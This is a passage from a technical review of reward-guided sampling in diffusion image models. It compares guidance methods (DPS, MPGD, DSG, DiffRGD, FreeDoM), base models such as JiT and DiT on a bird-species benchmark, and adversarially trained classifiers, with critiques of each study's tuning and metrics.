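The study repeats these tests with 100 denoising steps, and the order changes. This table gives PSNR only. The 100-step inpainting test used 100 photographs instead of 150.

| Method | Motion deblurring, 1,000 steps | Motion deblurring, 100 steps | Inpainting, 1,000 steps | Inpainting, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS (no remedy) | 24.47 | 20.63 | 30.44 | 26.09 |
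| MPGD (projection) | 23.15 | 23.13 | 27.51 | 28.13 |
| DSG (shell) | 26.80 | 24.81 | 31.03 | 31.25 |
| DiffRGD (shell) | 25.84 | 24.88 | 34.04 | 34.29 |
| ADMMDiff | 27.26 | 23.16 | 32.38 | 29.09 |

At 100 steps, projection has a higher PSNR than DPS on all four tasks, though its own scores have barely changed. On motion deblurring, its PSNR went from 23.15 to 23.13, while that of DPS fell by almost 4 points. DPS still has a slightly higher SSIM on all four tasks. On the more varied photographs of ImageNet, where the study ran inpainting and super-resolution at 100 steps, projection has higher PSNR and SSIM than DPS.

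The settings probably explain much of the reversal. At every step, DPS adds the gradient multiplied by a guidance strength, which the study kept at 1 for both the 100-step and 1,000-step runs. The shorter run therefore receives roughly a tenth of the total guidance. The loss is an unsquared distance, so its gradient doesn't grow to compensate when the mismatch stays large.

The study also left MPGD's strength unchanged, but its version of MPGD corrects for the number of steps automatically. MPGD shifts the clean-image estimate x̂₀ by −ηg. In the algorithm that *DiffRGD* prints, the sampler then recalculates the noise estimate from the shifted x̂₀, which cancels most of the shift. With the study's noise schedule, the part that reaches xₜ₋₁ works out as

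−ηg · (αₜ₋₁ − αₜ) / (√αₜ₋₁ · (1 − αₜ))

With a tenth as many steps, αₜ₋₁ − αₜ is about ten times as large, so the total push stays about the same. The original algorithm by He and colleagues keeps the network's own noise estimate and has no such factor. They instead set the weight by hand, from 20 at 20 steps to 5 at 100 steps.

DSG's step length depends on σₜ, which also grows when there are fewer steps. ADMMDiff and DiffRGD have no such automatic correction, but the study changed several of their settings between budgets. For example, it changed ADMMDiff's inner rounds per step from one to ten. DPS was thus the only method whose push fell sharply as the number of steps fell and whose settings the study left unchanged.

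Yang and colleagues retuned DPS, multiplying its strength by 10 at 100 steps and by 20 at 50 and 20 steps. At 100 steps it then scored 27.73 on inpainting with about 92% of the pixels missing, higher than the 26.09 from the untuned version in *DiffRGD*, where only 70% were missing. Retuning therefore seems to recover a good part of the loss, but not all of it. DSG scored 30.95 in the same test, and at 20 steps it scored 27.53 against 12.08 for DPS. A shell constraint has an advantage when computation is limited, even over a better-tuned baseline.

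MPGD's original evidence comes entirely from short runs. He and colleagues tested super-resolution at 20, 50 and 100 steps, where MPGD beat DPS on KID, LPIPS and speed. They rescaled MPGD's weight for each budget and left DPS's at its default of 0.3. These budgets are reasonable given their stated aim of good results with little computation, but they exclude the long runs in which DPS later came out ahead. MPGD's speed advantage over DPS also disappears in the later study, *DiffRGD*, which reports about 22 seconds for both. On a face-matching task, He and colleagues had measured 6.9 seconds per image for one form of MPGD and 10.7 for FreeDoM.

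### What projection adds to the shortcut

MPGD combines the projection with a shortcut, applying the gradient directly to x̂₀. He et al. justify the two together. If the data manifold is flat, noisy versions of real images lie at a nearly constant distance from it. If the update then moves x̂₀ along the manifold, x̂₀ remains a possible image, and adding the usual noise gives a typical noisy image that the denoiser can handle.

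The argument depends on the manifold being flat, because a long enough tangent step leaves a curved one. The autoencoder also distorts every image slightly, and He and colleagues add the reconstruction error back after each update to reduce this distortion.

They checked the idea by measuring how closely the loss gradient aligns with the direction in which the base model's probability changes fastest. A gradient that runs along the manifold should score near zero. DPS deviated strongly from zero at the start of sampling, and the shortcut without projection deviated moderately near the end. Projection brought the score close to zero. To save time, they normally project during only a fifth of the process, starting at the halfway point.

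Their face-matching experiment compares the shortcut with and without projection at the same guidance weight. Each method generated 1,000 faces in 50 steps, steered to resemble reference photographs. MPGD-AE passes the gradient through the autoencoder, while MPGD-Z changes the compressed code, then decodes it. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Method | Face mismatch | KID |
|---|---|---|
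| No guidance | 1.3914 | 0.0442 |
| FreeDoM | 0.5690 | 0.0452 |
| MPGD without projection | 0.5163 | 0.0473 |
| MPGD-AE | 0.5309 | 0.0467 |
| MPGD-Z | 0.5791 | 0.0445 |

Unprojected MPGD lowers the face mismatch by 0.875 and raises KID by 0.0031. MPGD-Z loses 7% of that improvement and removes 90% of the increase in KID. Lowering the guidance strength would do as well only if nearly all the increase in KID came with the last 7% of the improvement. This is possible, since the damage from guidance is often concentrated at high strengths, but He and colleagues didn't run the weaker settings needed to check.

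FreeDoM uses no projection, yet it loses only 6% of the improvement and removes 68% of the damage. Its gradient passes through the denoiser, which the shortcut skips, so the shortcut may cause much of the damage that the projection repairs. This interpretation is tentative because all the KID differences are small and reported without error bars.

A different kind of projection gives stronger evidence that it matters which direction is removed from the gradient. Zirvi, Tolooshams and Anandkumar (2024), in *Diffusion State-Guided Projected Gradient for Inverse Problems*, consider MPGD too dependent on the quality of its autoencoder, so their method, DiffStateGrad, does not use one. It treats the current noisy image as a matrix, finds the row and column patterns that account for most of the image's variation, and keeps only the part of the gradient that can be built from those patterns.

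The DiffStateGrad experiments added the projection to PSLD, a restoration method that works in a compressed image space, and compared it with a projection onto random directions. The random projection also removes part of the gradient, so it should help too if projection works merely by weakening the guidance. Instead, it lowered PSNR on inpainting from 29.05 without projection to 27.30, while DiffStateGrad raised it to 31.68.

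Zirvi and colleagues also increased the guidance strength. With a large step, PSLD had an LPIPS of 0.463 without projection and 0.165 with it. PSLD without projection scored 0.246 in the control experiment, which is better than 0.463 but still much worse than the projected result. These are restoration tasks, in which the damaged photograph already determines much of the answer, whereas a style or preference reward gives far less information about the correct image. Still, the results suggest that MPGD did poorly at 1,000 steps because of its particular projection or settings, not because of projection in general.

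### Faces, sketches and styles

*DiffRGD* leaves MPGD out of its main table of face-generation tests, where the rewards come from neural networks. Shen and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison. They ran MPGD-Z and FreeDoM with the same face model, for 100 steps on 1,000 samples per task. The distance is the mismatch between the generated face and the condition.

| Condition | FreeDoM distance | MPGD-Z distance | FreeDoM FID | MPGD-Z FID |
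|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map | 1657.0 | 1976.0 | 38.65 | 39.81 |
| Sketch | 34.21 | 37.23 | 52.18 | 54.18 |
| Text | 11.17 | 10.78 | 46.13 | 42.45 |

FreeDoM dominates for segmentation maps and sketches, and projection dominates for text. Shen and colleagues steered an ImageNet model with text and found that MPGD tended to overlook parts of the prompt, while FreeDoM sometimes produced badly shaped objects. One would expect this if projection blocks some improvement along with the exploitation. Shen and colleagues couldn't use MPGD-Z in their human motion tests because there was no autoencoder for the data.

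Results for painting styles are ambiguous. He and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion towards the style of a reference picture while it also followed a text prompt. FreeDoM lowered the style distance from 761 to 499 and the CLIP score by 1.5 points. MPGD lowered the distance by a further 58 and the CLIP score by another 3.5 points. He and colleagues call MPGD's result a "sweet spot", but the two methods could just as well be strong and weak settings on the same trade-off curve.

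*DiffRGD* repeated the style test on 100 pairs of prompts and paintings. The CLIP scores were almost identical, between 0.183 and 0.186. The style distance was 6.35 for FreeDoM, 6.02 for MPGD, 5.15 for DSG and 4.85 for DiffRGD. Here the shell methods did match the style better while following the prompt about equally well. However, CLIP supplied the features for both the steering loss and the style distance, so exploitation could account for some of the gain.

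### The price of a closer match

The most informative experiment in *DiffRGD* varies the guidance strength. The sampler has to generate a face that fits a segmentation map, which labels each pixel as hair, skin, eyes and so on. The BiSeNet network then produces the same kind of map from the generated face. The score is mIoU, the average overlap between matching regions of the two maps, where 1 is a perfect fit. The experiment uses 100 images per setting.

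The last column divides each increase in FID by the increase in mIoU since the previous row. The same ratio shows how much FID falls per unit of mIoU lost when the guidance is turned down, which corresponds to moving up the table.

| Method | Strength | mIoU | FID | FID points per further 0.01 of mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 0.05 | 0.53 | 95.69 | – |
| DSG | 0.1 | 0.76 | 110.00 | 0.6 |
| DSG | 0.2 | 0.90 | 157.82 | 3.4 |
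| DSG | 0.3 | 0.93 | 248.77 | 30.3 |
| DiffRGD | 10 | 0.74 | 80.73 | – |
| DiffRGD | 30 | 0.82 | 89.03 | 1.0 |
| DiffRGD | 50 | 0.84 | 93.47 | 2.2 |
| DiffRGD | 100 | 0.86 | 108.33 | 7.4 |

With both methods, each further gain in fit loses more realism than the last. DSG loses about fifty times as much realism over its last 0.01 of fit as over 0.01 at the bottom of its range. These estimates are rough where the steps are small, because the figures are rounded. A measured increase of 0.03 could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04, so DSG's final loss per 0.01 is between 23 and 45.

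The price column alone makes DSG look cheaper at the start, at 0.6 against 1.0, but that compares different parts of the two curves. DSG's cheap gains come between 0.53 and 0.76, where DiffRGD has almost no data. At matched mIoU, DiffRGD is clearly ahead:

| mIoU | DSG FID | DiffRGD FID | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 110.0 | 82.8 (interpolated) | 27 |
| 0.82 | 130.5 (interpolated) | 89.0 | 41 |
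| 0.86 | 144.2 (interpolated) | 108.3 | 36 |

Straight-line interpolation probably overstates DSG's FID somewhat, because its FID rises faster as mIoU increases. But even if DSG's FID kept rising at the 0.6 rate from mIoU 0.76 to 0.86, it would reach 116, still above DiffRGD's 108. Without interpolation, DiffRGD's weakest setting beats DSG's weakest on both mIoU and FID, and its strongest setting beats DSG's 0.1 setting on both.

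FID is unreliable with only 100 images, but the study's main table allows a check because it tests the same segmentation settings, 0.1 for DSG and 30 for DiffRGD, on 150 images. Both FIDs are about 7 points higher there, at 117.48 for DSG and 96.10 for DiffRGD, but the gap between them hardly changes, from 21.0 to 21.4. Differences of a few points between neighbouring settings therefore mean little, but DiffRGD's lead at matched mIoU is probably real.

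Only DSG reaches an mIoU above 0.86. DiffRGD might also do so at a strength above 100, which the study didn't include. If its FID kept rising with mIoU at a rate of 7.4, it would have an FID of about 138 at an mIoU of 0.90, compared with 158 for DSG, but that rate was still increasing when the sweep ended.

DSG's highest scores are of doubtful value. The paper describes severe degradation in DSG's images at large strengths, yet BiSeNet still detects nearly every region in the right place. Because BiSeNet also provided the steering gradient, the evaluation is circular, and the rise from 0.90 to 0.93 looks like reward exploitation. Scoring the images with a different segmentation network would show how much of the 0.93 is genuine. The sketch and face-matching tests have the same problem, since the networks used for guidance are also used for scoring.

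The sweep has no curve for unremedied guidance, so it can't provide the lower-strength baseline. FreeDoM appears only in the main table, at a single strength, with an mIoU of 0.622 and an FID of 156.02. In the same table, DSG has 0.750 and 117.48, and DiffRGD has 0.804 and 96.10. At these settings, both shell methods do better than FreeDoM on both reward and realism. If weaker guidance always lowers mIoU, FreeDoM could not match their scores at a lower strength. But if its guidance is so strong that it spoils the face and the regions no longer fit, a weaker setting might improve both numbers. Without a sweep for FreeDoM, we can't tell which of these is true.

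The other face tests use one setting per method. For sketches, DSG reduced the mismatch from FreeDoM's 30.85 to 21.36 but raised the FID from 101.90 to 107.00, while DiffRGD improved both, to 19.48 and 87.82. For face matching, both shell methods beat FreeDoM on both measures. Yang and colleagues also found that DSG beat FreeDoM on both measures in a test on 1,000 images, though their FIDs are on a different scale (34 for DSG, compared with 95 for DSG in *DiffRGD*).

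DiffRGD's better results take more computation. It needed 16.2 seconds for each segmentation-guided face, while DSG needed 4.4. The study didn't give DSG extra denoising steps to match, so some of DiffRGD's lead may come from the extra computation. Neither method is much use for samplers that add no noise during generation, because with σₜ = 0 the sphere shrinks to a single point and there is no direction left to choose. *DiffRGD* lists deterministic samplers and flow matching, a related way of generating images, as cases its method can't handle directly.

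### Less variety from the same sketch

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DSG improves quality and speed but reduces variety. An ordinary sampler adds noise in every direction, so it can produce many different faces from one sketch. DSG replaces much of that noise with a fixed direction, and at a guidance rate of 1 the starting noise determines the whole path. A low rate helps, as does guiding only every fifth or twentieth step in long runs, but Yang and colleagues say the problem is inherent in the method.

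DiffRGD begins each step from a random point on the sphere, which might preserve more variety, at least at low strengths. Neither paper measures this, and their FIDs probably wouldn't reveal a loss of variety, because the sketches and reference photographs already differ from one another. A method that always drew the same face for a given sketch would still produce 150 different faces from 150 sketches.

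## Guidance toward bird species, compared at equal classifier accuracy

The *DiffRGD* experiments kept the base model fixed and changed the guidance method. Lee and Lee instead applied one method, DPS, to six pretrained models without any remedy. DPS is the plain reward guidance used in the *DiffRGD* experiments. They argue that guidance damages some models more than others, depending on what the network learned to predict.

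A denoising network can predict the noise ε, the clean image x, or the velocity v = x − ε, which points from the noise to the image. DiT predicts noise, SiT and PixelFlow predict velocity, and JiT, which comes in sizes B, L and H, predicts the clean image. DiT and SiT work on a compressed image of 4,096 numbers, while PixelFlow and JiT work on all 196,608 pixel values. Without a reward, the four main models (DiT, SiT, PixelFlow and JiT-H) have almost the same published FID on ImageNet, about 2.

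### The bird benchmark

ImageNet labels birds broadly, with classes such as "hummingbird". Lee and Lee matched 30 of these classes to 143 species from a separate dataset of bird photographs, with 2 to 20 species per class. Classifier-free guidance steers each picture towards the broad class. The reward comes from a species classifier, whose gradient has to turn any hummingbird into, say, a ruby-throated one. The species often differ in small details of plumage, beak and eyes.

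At each guidance strength, each model made 64 pictures per species, or 9,152 in all. Lee and Lee tried 5 to 10 strengths per model, including zero. Accuracy is the share of pictures that a second classifier assigned to the intended species.

Using separate classifiers to guide and grade the images avoids the most basic kind of circular evaluation, but the two classifiers are similar. In *Bird Classifier EfficientNet-B2*, dennisjooo reports fine-tuning the guiding classifier on 84,635 photographs of 525 species. In *Bird Species Classifier*, chriamue used the same dataset and the same EfficientNet family of networks for the grader.

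Accuracy was low throughout. The grader correctly identifies 96.8% of real photographs, but no model got above 29.6%. If every unguided picture showed one of the listed species in its class, 30 in 143 (21%) would match their target by chance. Without guidance, the models matched only about 14%, presumably because some pictures showed unlisted birds or confused the grader. The main comparison is made at 26.6% accuracy, which is nearly double the unguided rate but still means that almost three in four pictures miss their target.

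### Child FID

Lee and Lee report FID against ImageNet (parent FID) and against the bird dataset (child FID). Parent FID can rise either because guidance distorts the pictures or because it succeeds in narrowing them to the target species. Child FID is meant to separate the two cases, since it should fall as the pictures look more like the target birds and rise if they become distorted. None of the 17 earlier method papers that Lee and Lee surveyed used a similar measure.

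The ImageNet figures don't quite fit this account. With the two smaller JiT models, weak guidance improved both distances. The unguided values are also surprisingly low. DiT and JiT-H both start at 5.5, although a set containing only birds should be far from a reference full of dogs, cars and furniture. The name "parent FID" suggests that the reference may instead have been photographs of the 30 parent classes. Successful guidance could still raise the distance to those photographs, but probably by less.

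Lee and Lee compute child FID by pooling all the species and comparing the pool with about 90,000 photographs, because sixty-four pictures are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. If a model drew every black swan as a painted bunting and every painted bunting as a black swan, child FID wouldn't change. The reference photographs also cover all 525 species in the dataset, including 382 that the models never had to draw. The dataset's curator cropped them to make the bird fill at least half the frame, so a model can lower its child FID by making close-ups of the wrong bird. Child FID is best read as a measure of resemblance to this collection of bird photographs, with accuracy used to check the species.

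### The result at equal accuracy

The table gives part of the sweep. Lower is better for both distances.

| Base model | Predicts | Guidance strength | Accuracy | FID against ImageNet | Child FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-H | clean image | 0 | 14.0% | 5.5 | 41.0 |
| JiT-H | clean image | 3 | 26.6% | 6.9 | 32.9 |
| JiT-H | clean image | 10 | 26.6% | 14.8 | 31.4 |
| DiT | noise | 0 | 14.1% | 5.5 | 42.8 |
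| DiT | noise | 0.1 | 26.7% | 6.7 | 38.1 |
| DiT | noise | 0.5 | 29.6% | 14.2 | 36.7 |
| SiT | velocity | 0 | 13.7% | 5.1 | 41.6 |
| SiT | velocity | 0.1 | 22.3% | 6.5 | 38.2 |
| SiT | velocity | 1 | 26.6% | 8.2 | 34.7 |
| PixelFlow | velocity | 0 | 13.6% | 6.3 | 44.1 |
| PixelFlow | velocity | 2 | 20.1% | 11.7 | 36.2 |
| PixelFlow | velocity | 5 | 18.1% | 28.2 | 47.7 |

At about 26.6% accuracy, child FID is 32.9 for JiT-H, 34.7 for SiT and 38.1 for DiT. Someone who looked only at accuracy and FID against ImageNet would think JiT-H and DiT equally good.

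Without reward guidance, DiT's child FID is already 1.8 points worse than JiT-H's. Guidance widens the gap to 5.3 points because it lowers JiT-H's child FID by 8.1 points and DiT's by only 4.7. Both models therefore end up closer to real bird photographs than they began, although Lee and Lee describe the gap as manifold damage.

Matching on accuracy also leaves some choice in what to compare. JiT-H has the same accuracy at strengths 3 and 10, but at 10 its FID against ImageNet is twice as high and its child FID is 1.5 points lower. JiT-H has a lower child FID than DiT at every accuracy both models reach and at every level of FID against ImageNet they share, so its lead doesn't depend on which measure is matched. The order of SiT and DiT does. At strength 0.1, the two models are nearly equal on both distances and DiT is 4 points more accurate. At equal accuracy, SiT has the lower child FID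 but the higher FID against ImageNet.

DiT reaches the highest accuracy of any model. Lee and Lee think it did so by producing patterns that raise classifier scores, because between strengths 0.1 and 0.5 its FID against ImageNet doubled while its child FID hardly improved. They may be right, but their own rule counts a rise in FID against ImageNet with a fall in child FID as success, and DiT meets that rule at every strength they tried.

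PixelFlow shows the clearest sign of damage. Guidance first improves its child FID from 44.1 to 36.2, then worsens it to 47.7. Child FID also rises for SiT and the JiT models at their highest strengths, but only by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Heavier steering doesn't fully explain the contrast, because JiT-B still has a child FID of 33.2 when its FID against ImageNet reaches 21.8, while PixelFlow's child FID is already 38.5 when its FID against ImageNet is 16.5. PixelFlow's accuracy also falls beyond strength 0.5. The results don't include the guiding classifier's confidence, so it is unclear whether the reward kept rising, which would be exploitation, or the guidance stopped working.

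### Realistic but repetitive

Precision and recall, which Lee and Lee calculated from DINOv2 features, suggest that DiT's main weakness is a lack of variety. DiT had the highest precision of the six models, peaking at 0.24 against about 0.19 for JiT-H, but its recall never exceeded about 0.49, while JiT-H reached 0.59. In random samples under strong guidance, DiT repeated the same poses against dark backgrounds, while JiT-H lost fine detail but kept varied poses and settings.

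This fits poorly with the idea that guidance pushed DiT off the data manifold. Off-manifold pictures should have low precision, but DiT's precision was 0.19 even at the highest guidance strength, no worse than JiT-H's. Child FID would also rise if DiT produced a narrow range of fairly realistic pictures. Variety doesn't depend only on the prediction target, though. JiT-B, the smallest clean-image model, covered less of the real data than DiT did, with a recall of 0.37 compared with 0.49 for JiT-L.

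### Errors in the predicted noise

Lee and Lee blame the conversion from predicted noise to the clean-image estimate x̂, which multiplies any error in the prediction by (1 − t)/t, or 99 at t = 0.01. A velocity network gives x̂ = z + (1 − t)·v̂, where z is the noisy picture and v̂ the predicted velocity, so its error is multiplied by only 1 − t. A clean-image network outputs x̂ directly, so its error doesn't change.

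The factor of 99 exaggerates the problem for two reasons. First, it applies only near the start. Lee and Lee also add up the errors over a whole run. If the network's own error is the same size at every step, a run starting at t = 0.01 gives totals of about 3.6 for noise, 1.0 for clean images and 0.5 for velocity. Second, equal errors in noise and in clean images don't mean equally good networks. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) gives the exact conversions between the predictions of perfect networks, which all imply the same x̂. Even a perfect network can't know the true image, so its predictions contain errors. At t = 0.01, an error of 1 in its clean image corresponds to an error of only about 0.01 in its noise, and multiplying by 99 brings that back to about 1.

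So the amplification does harm only if real networks are less precise than that at high noise, and there is good reason to think they are. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) observed that a noise predictor has to cancel the existing noise almost exactly, and that predicting the clean image seems much easier when there is a lot of noise.

These totals also favour velocity over clean images, the opposite of what Lee and Lee found. To explain their result, Lee and Lee need a second argument, about dimension. Realistic images vary in relatively few ways, whereas noise varies in every direction. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) works this out for data confined to an l-dimensional subspace of an h-dimensional space. Unlike a clean-image target, the velocity target then includes pure noise outside the subspace, with an average squared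 length of h − l, and the network has to use capacity to reproduce it.

### The crossed-lines test

The small networks in the crossed-lines test differ only in their prediction target, so the test isolates its effect. A fixed random matrix embeds the plane of the two lines in the larger space, and guidance pushes each sample towards one of the lines. A sample counts as on the manifold if it is at least as close to the line as 95% of the real data are. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 samples that qualified, all at the same guidance strength.

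| Network predicts | 2 dimensions | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 72.4 | 93.3 |
| Velocity | 96.2 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 |
| Noise | 65.8 | 76.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 0.5 |

The order is the same at every dimension, and it stayed the same when Lee and Lee replaced the lines with two half-circles. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the dip to 72.4 suggests that repeating the run could change the numbers a good deal. All the rates may also be too high, because Lee and Lee project each sample back onto the original plane before measuring the distance. A sample that has drifted far into the other 510 dimensions can therefore still count as on the line.

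*Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) gives a further reason to doubt that guidance caused the collapse at 512 dimensions. In a very similar experiment with no reward, its network, also 256 units wide, failed badly at that dimension when it predicted noise or velocity. Lee and Lee give no unguided rates for comparison. Their noise predictor also satisfied the classifier only 56.6% of the time at 512 dimensions, barely better than chance, so it wasn't exploiting the reward, and the generator itself seems to have been broken. The velocity network at 128 dimensions is a better example of exploitation, because the classifier accepted 99.5% of its samples but only 43.7% were on the line.

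The two-dimensional column better supports the amplification argument, even though its gap is smaller. A network 256 units wide has plenty of capacity for two dimensions, yet under guidance the noise predictor kept only 65.8% of its samples on the line, while the clean-data predictor kept all of them.

### Other differences between the models

The capacity problem probably doesn't affect the full-size models that JiT beat. Li and He, who developed JiT, trained the same kind of network with each prediction target. JiT reads a picture in square patches. With 768 numbers per patch, the FIDs were 8.6 for clean images, 96.5 for velocity and 372.4 for noise. With 48 numbers per patch, they were 3.6, 3.5 and 3.6. Among the full-size models, DiT and SiT have 16 numbers per patch and PixelFlow has 48.

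PixelFlow is Lee and Lee's main evidence that the prediction target matters more than the choice between pixels and a compressed space, because it works on pixels like JiT but predicts velocity. But it differs from JiT in another way that could matter a lot for birds. It generates images in stages of increasing resolution, adding fresh noise between stages (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025, *PixelFlow*). In the four-stage version that Lee and Lee used, the first stage is only 32 pixels wide, so a species classifier can't get much useful information about beaks and eye markings from it.

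Lee and Lee treat DiT and SiT as differing only in prediction target, because they share an architecture, a size and a compressed space. Ma, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *SiT*, changed DiT into SiT one step at a time and found other differences. Switching from a noise-type target to velocity, with equivalent weighting of the training loss, moved FID from 39.1 to 39.8. Changing the schedule for mixing image and noise then moved it to 34.8. These results were measured without a reward, and guidance might respond differently. But the schedule and the sampler also differ between the two models in the bird test, so comparing them can't separate those effects from the effect of the target.

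The computing budget also suited some models better than others. Lee and Lee allowed about 100 network evaluations per picture, which is the published best setting for JiT-H, but DiT and SiT normally use 250.

Model size doesn't explain JiT's advantage. JiT-B has 131 million parameters against DiT's 675 million, and it started with the worst child FID of the six models, 46.4. Guidance lowered that to 31.3, while DiT's best was 36.7. The JiT models also did best with two other guidance methods, LGD and FreeDoM, and on a set of 34 butterfly species, so their advantage is unlikely to be a fluke of the bird benchmark. But every test used the same pretrained models, so other differences between them could still explain it.

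Lee and Lee say they couldn't guide JiT versions trained on each target because the noise and velocity versions don't work at 256 pixels. Both work at 64 pixels, where Li and He got the nearly equal FIDs above with 48 numbers per patch. Guiding the three 64-pixel models would be a much cleaner test.

### Changing the base model instead of adding a remedy

A user who wants 26.6% accuracy can lower child FID by 5.3 points by replacing DiT with JiT-H. Reducing DiT's guidance strength from 0.1 to 0.05 instead loses 2.8 points of accuracy and raises child FID by 1.2 points, because the pictures move away from the target species. No strength in DiT's sweep comes within 3 points of JiT-H's child FID of 32.9. To improve on the switch, a remedy for DiT would have to lower child FID by more than 5.3 points at the same accuracy. JiT-B offers a similar gain with about a fifth of the computation per network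 pass.

Lee and Lee deliberately left out smoothing and other additions to DPS, so their results don't show how much a remedy would help each model, and the benefit could easily differ. For example, if projection works by removing errors that a noise predictor introduces, it may have little to remove in JiT. Remedies tested on different base models are therefore hard to rank, even if the rewards and metrics match.

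Switching is only possible where a suitable model exists, and these JiT models generate images from ImageNet classes, not text prompts. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) suggests a solution. It takes a text-to-image model trained to predict velocity in compressed space and continues training it on pixels. Training was stable with either velocity or clean images as the target, and clean images gave consistently better benchmark scores. Those scores are for ordinary generation. Steering the two resulting models with the same reward would test Lee and Lee's claim at full scale.

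## Robust classifiers and smoothed rewards

Replacing the base model, as in the bird benchmark, does not fix weaknesses in the reward itself. A robust reward is meant to fix them, either by training it differently or by smoothing it after training.

### Training a classifier on attacked images

Kawar and colleagues took the training route in 2022. Their base model draws 128-pixel ImageNet pictures and already knows which class to draw, and the classifier's gradient pushes each picture further towards that class. The usual classifier for this, which Dhariwal and Nichol released in 2021, had learned from noisy images. Kawar and colleagues kept its architecture but trained it from scratch with an extra step:

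1. The training program adds a random amount of noise to a labelled photograph x, giving xₜ.
2. An attacker changes xₜ in up to seven small steps, each in the direction that most raises the classifier's loss. The total change can't exceed a distance of 0.5, and the attack stops as soon as the classifier gets the label wrong.
3. The classifier learns to give the correct label y for the attacked image x̃ₜ.

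The training program minimises the average of

−log p(y | x̃ₜ, t)

over photographs, noise levels and noise samples. Stopping the attack early matters because a full attack on a very noisy image could overwhelm an untrained classifier. The attacks are also very small. Spread evenly over the image's 49,152 values, a distance of 0.5 is about 0.002 per value, while the noise in a fully noised image has a standard deviation of 1.

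An attack of size ρ raises the loss by roughly ρ times the length of the loss gradient, so adversarial training penalises large gradients. If the classifier recognises goldfinches partly by a faint pixel pattern, an attacker can erase the pattern with a tiny change and raise the loss. Erasing a yellow body takes a much larger change, so the classifier learns to rely on the body instead. Following its gradient towards "goldfinch" then adds yellow plumage to the image rather than a faint pattern.

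Kawar and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, a proof that a classifier's gradients can change without changing its loss, but it doesn't really apply to guidance. The proof adds the same function g(x) to every class's score. Guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, which is one class's score minus a term that combines all the scores, so g cancels out and the guidance stays the same. The practical argument still holds, because ordinary training evaluates the classifier's outputs only at sampled images and does little to control how steeply they change nearby.

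The ordinary classifier in this comparison is already partly robust because it was trained on images with Gaussian noise. Kawar and colleagues point out that such training also makes gradients easier to interpret, though less so than adversarial training. *CLIPAG* (2023) likewise credits both adversarial training and smoothing with random noise for gradients that resemble real objects. A robust classifier should therefore improve less on this ordinary classifier than on one trained only on clean images.

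### Was guidance strength tuned equally?

Each method generated 50,000 images, 50 per class.

| Guidance | Strength | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Most of the improvement in FID comes from having guidance at all. The robust classifier lowers it by only a further 0.12.

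Each classifier ran at its own best guidance strength. Dhariwal and Nichol had found 0.5 best for theirs, and Kawar and colleagues chose 1 after trying 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. That is a reasonable way to compare the lowest FIDs, but the robust classifier ran at twice the nominal strength. Stronger guidance raises precision and lowers recall with either classifier, so some of the difference in the table comes from guidance strength rather than robustness.

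An appendix gives precision and recall at matching strengths:

| Strength | Ordinary precision | Robust precision | Ordinary recall | Robust recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The robust classifier is at least as good on both measures at every strength, so its curve dominates. At a recall of 0.56, the ordinary classifier has an interpolated precision of about 0.785, compared with 0.82 for the robust one, so lowering the ordinary classifier's strength doesn't close the gap. The difference is negligible at low strengths and larger from strength 1 upwards, where a remedy for exploitation should help.

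The evidence from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel images, is weaker. Kawar and colleagues tried a range of strengths for both classifiers and got a best FID of 7.62 with the ordinary one and 7.58 with the robust one. They conclude that adjusting the strength can't bring the ordinary classifier up to the robust one's level. But they picked the robust classifier from 15 training configurations by its FID, and they describe only one version of the ordinary classifier. At the strength they used for that choice, 12 of the 15 configurations had a better FID than the ordinary classifier, though by at most 0.05.

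Neither test measures the reward. Kawar and colleagues don't report how confidently or how often a classifier recognised the intended class in the generated images, so we can't tell whether the robust classifier lowered the steering reward, or by how much. Their sweeps compare the robust classifier with weaker guidance only on realism and variety.

### What the human raters compared

FID may favour the ordinary classifier. Kawar and colleagues cite a concern that repeated classifier gradients act like an attack on Inception, the network used to compute FID, and could improve the score without improving the images. This was one reason they asked people to judge the images.

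They drew 200 class labels at random and, for each label, made one image per classifier from the same random seed. Raters saw the class name and both images in random order, and answered "Which image is more realistic, and more aligned to the description?" by choosing left, right or same. Each pair received between 19 and 36 answers, 5,018 in total.

Raters had a real but mild preference for the robust classifier's images. They chose the robust classifier's image in 40.4% of answers and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4%, and called the two the same in the rest. Excluding "same" answers, about 55% favored the robust classifier. By the same measure, a majority preferred the robust image in 123 pairs and the ordinary one in 63, with 14 ties. If we require 80% agreement, raters preferred the robust image in 21.5% of pairs and the ordinary one in 8.5%, and the remaining 70% have no winner. In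 the few examples where the ordinary classifier did better, its images mostly had better lighting, saturation or focus.

The survey also compared the robust classifier at strength 1 with the ordinary classifier at 0.5. This difference matters more for the survey than for FID, because a rater who sees one picture from each method can't notice a loss of variety, so stronger guidance has an advantage. At strength 1, the ordinary classifier's precision would have risen from 0.77 to 0.80, more than half the way to the robust classifier's 0.82. Some of the raters' preference may therefore come from the stronger guidance.

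### Averaging the loss over altered images

Adversarial training requires a new classifier and up to seven extra gradient calculations for each training batch. To keep using ready-made networks, Shen and colleagues instead smooth the gradient during sampling. Their method uses a single reward to score several versions of one image, which differs from averaging over several reward models.

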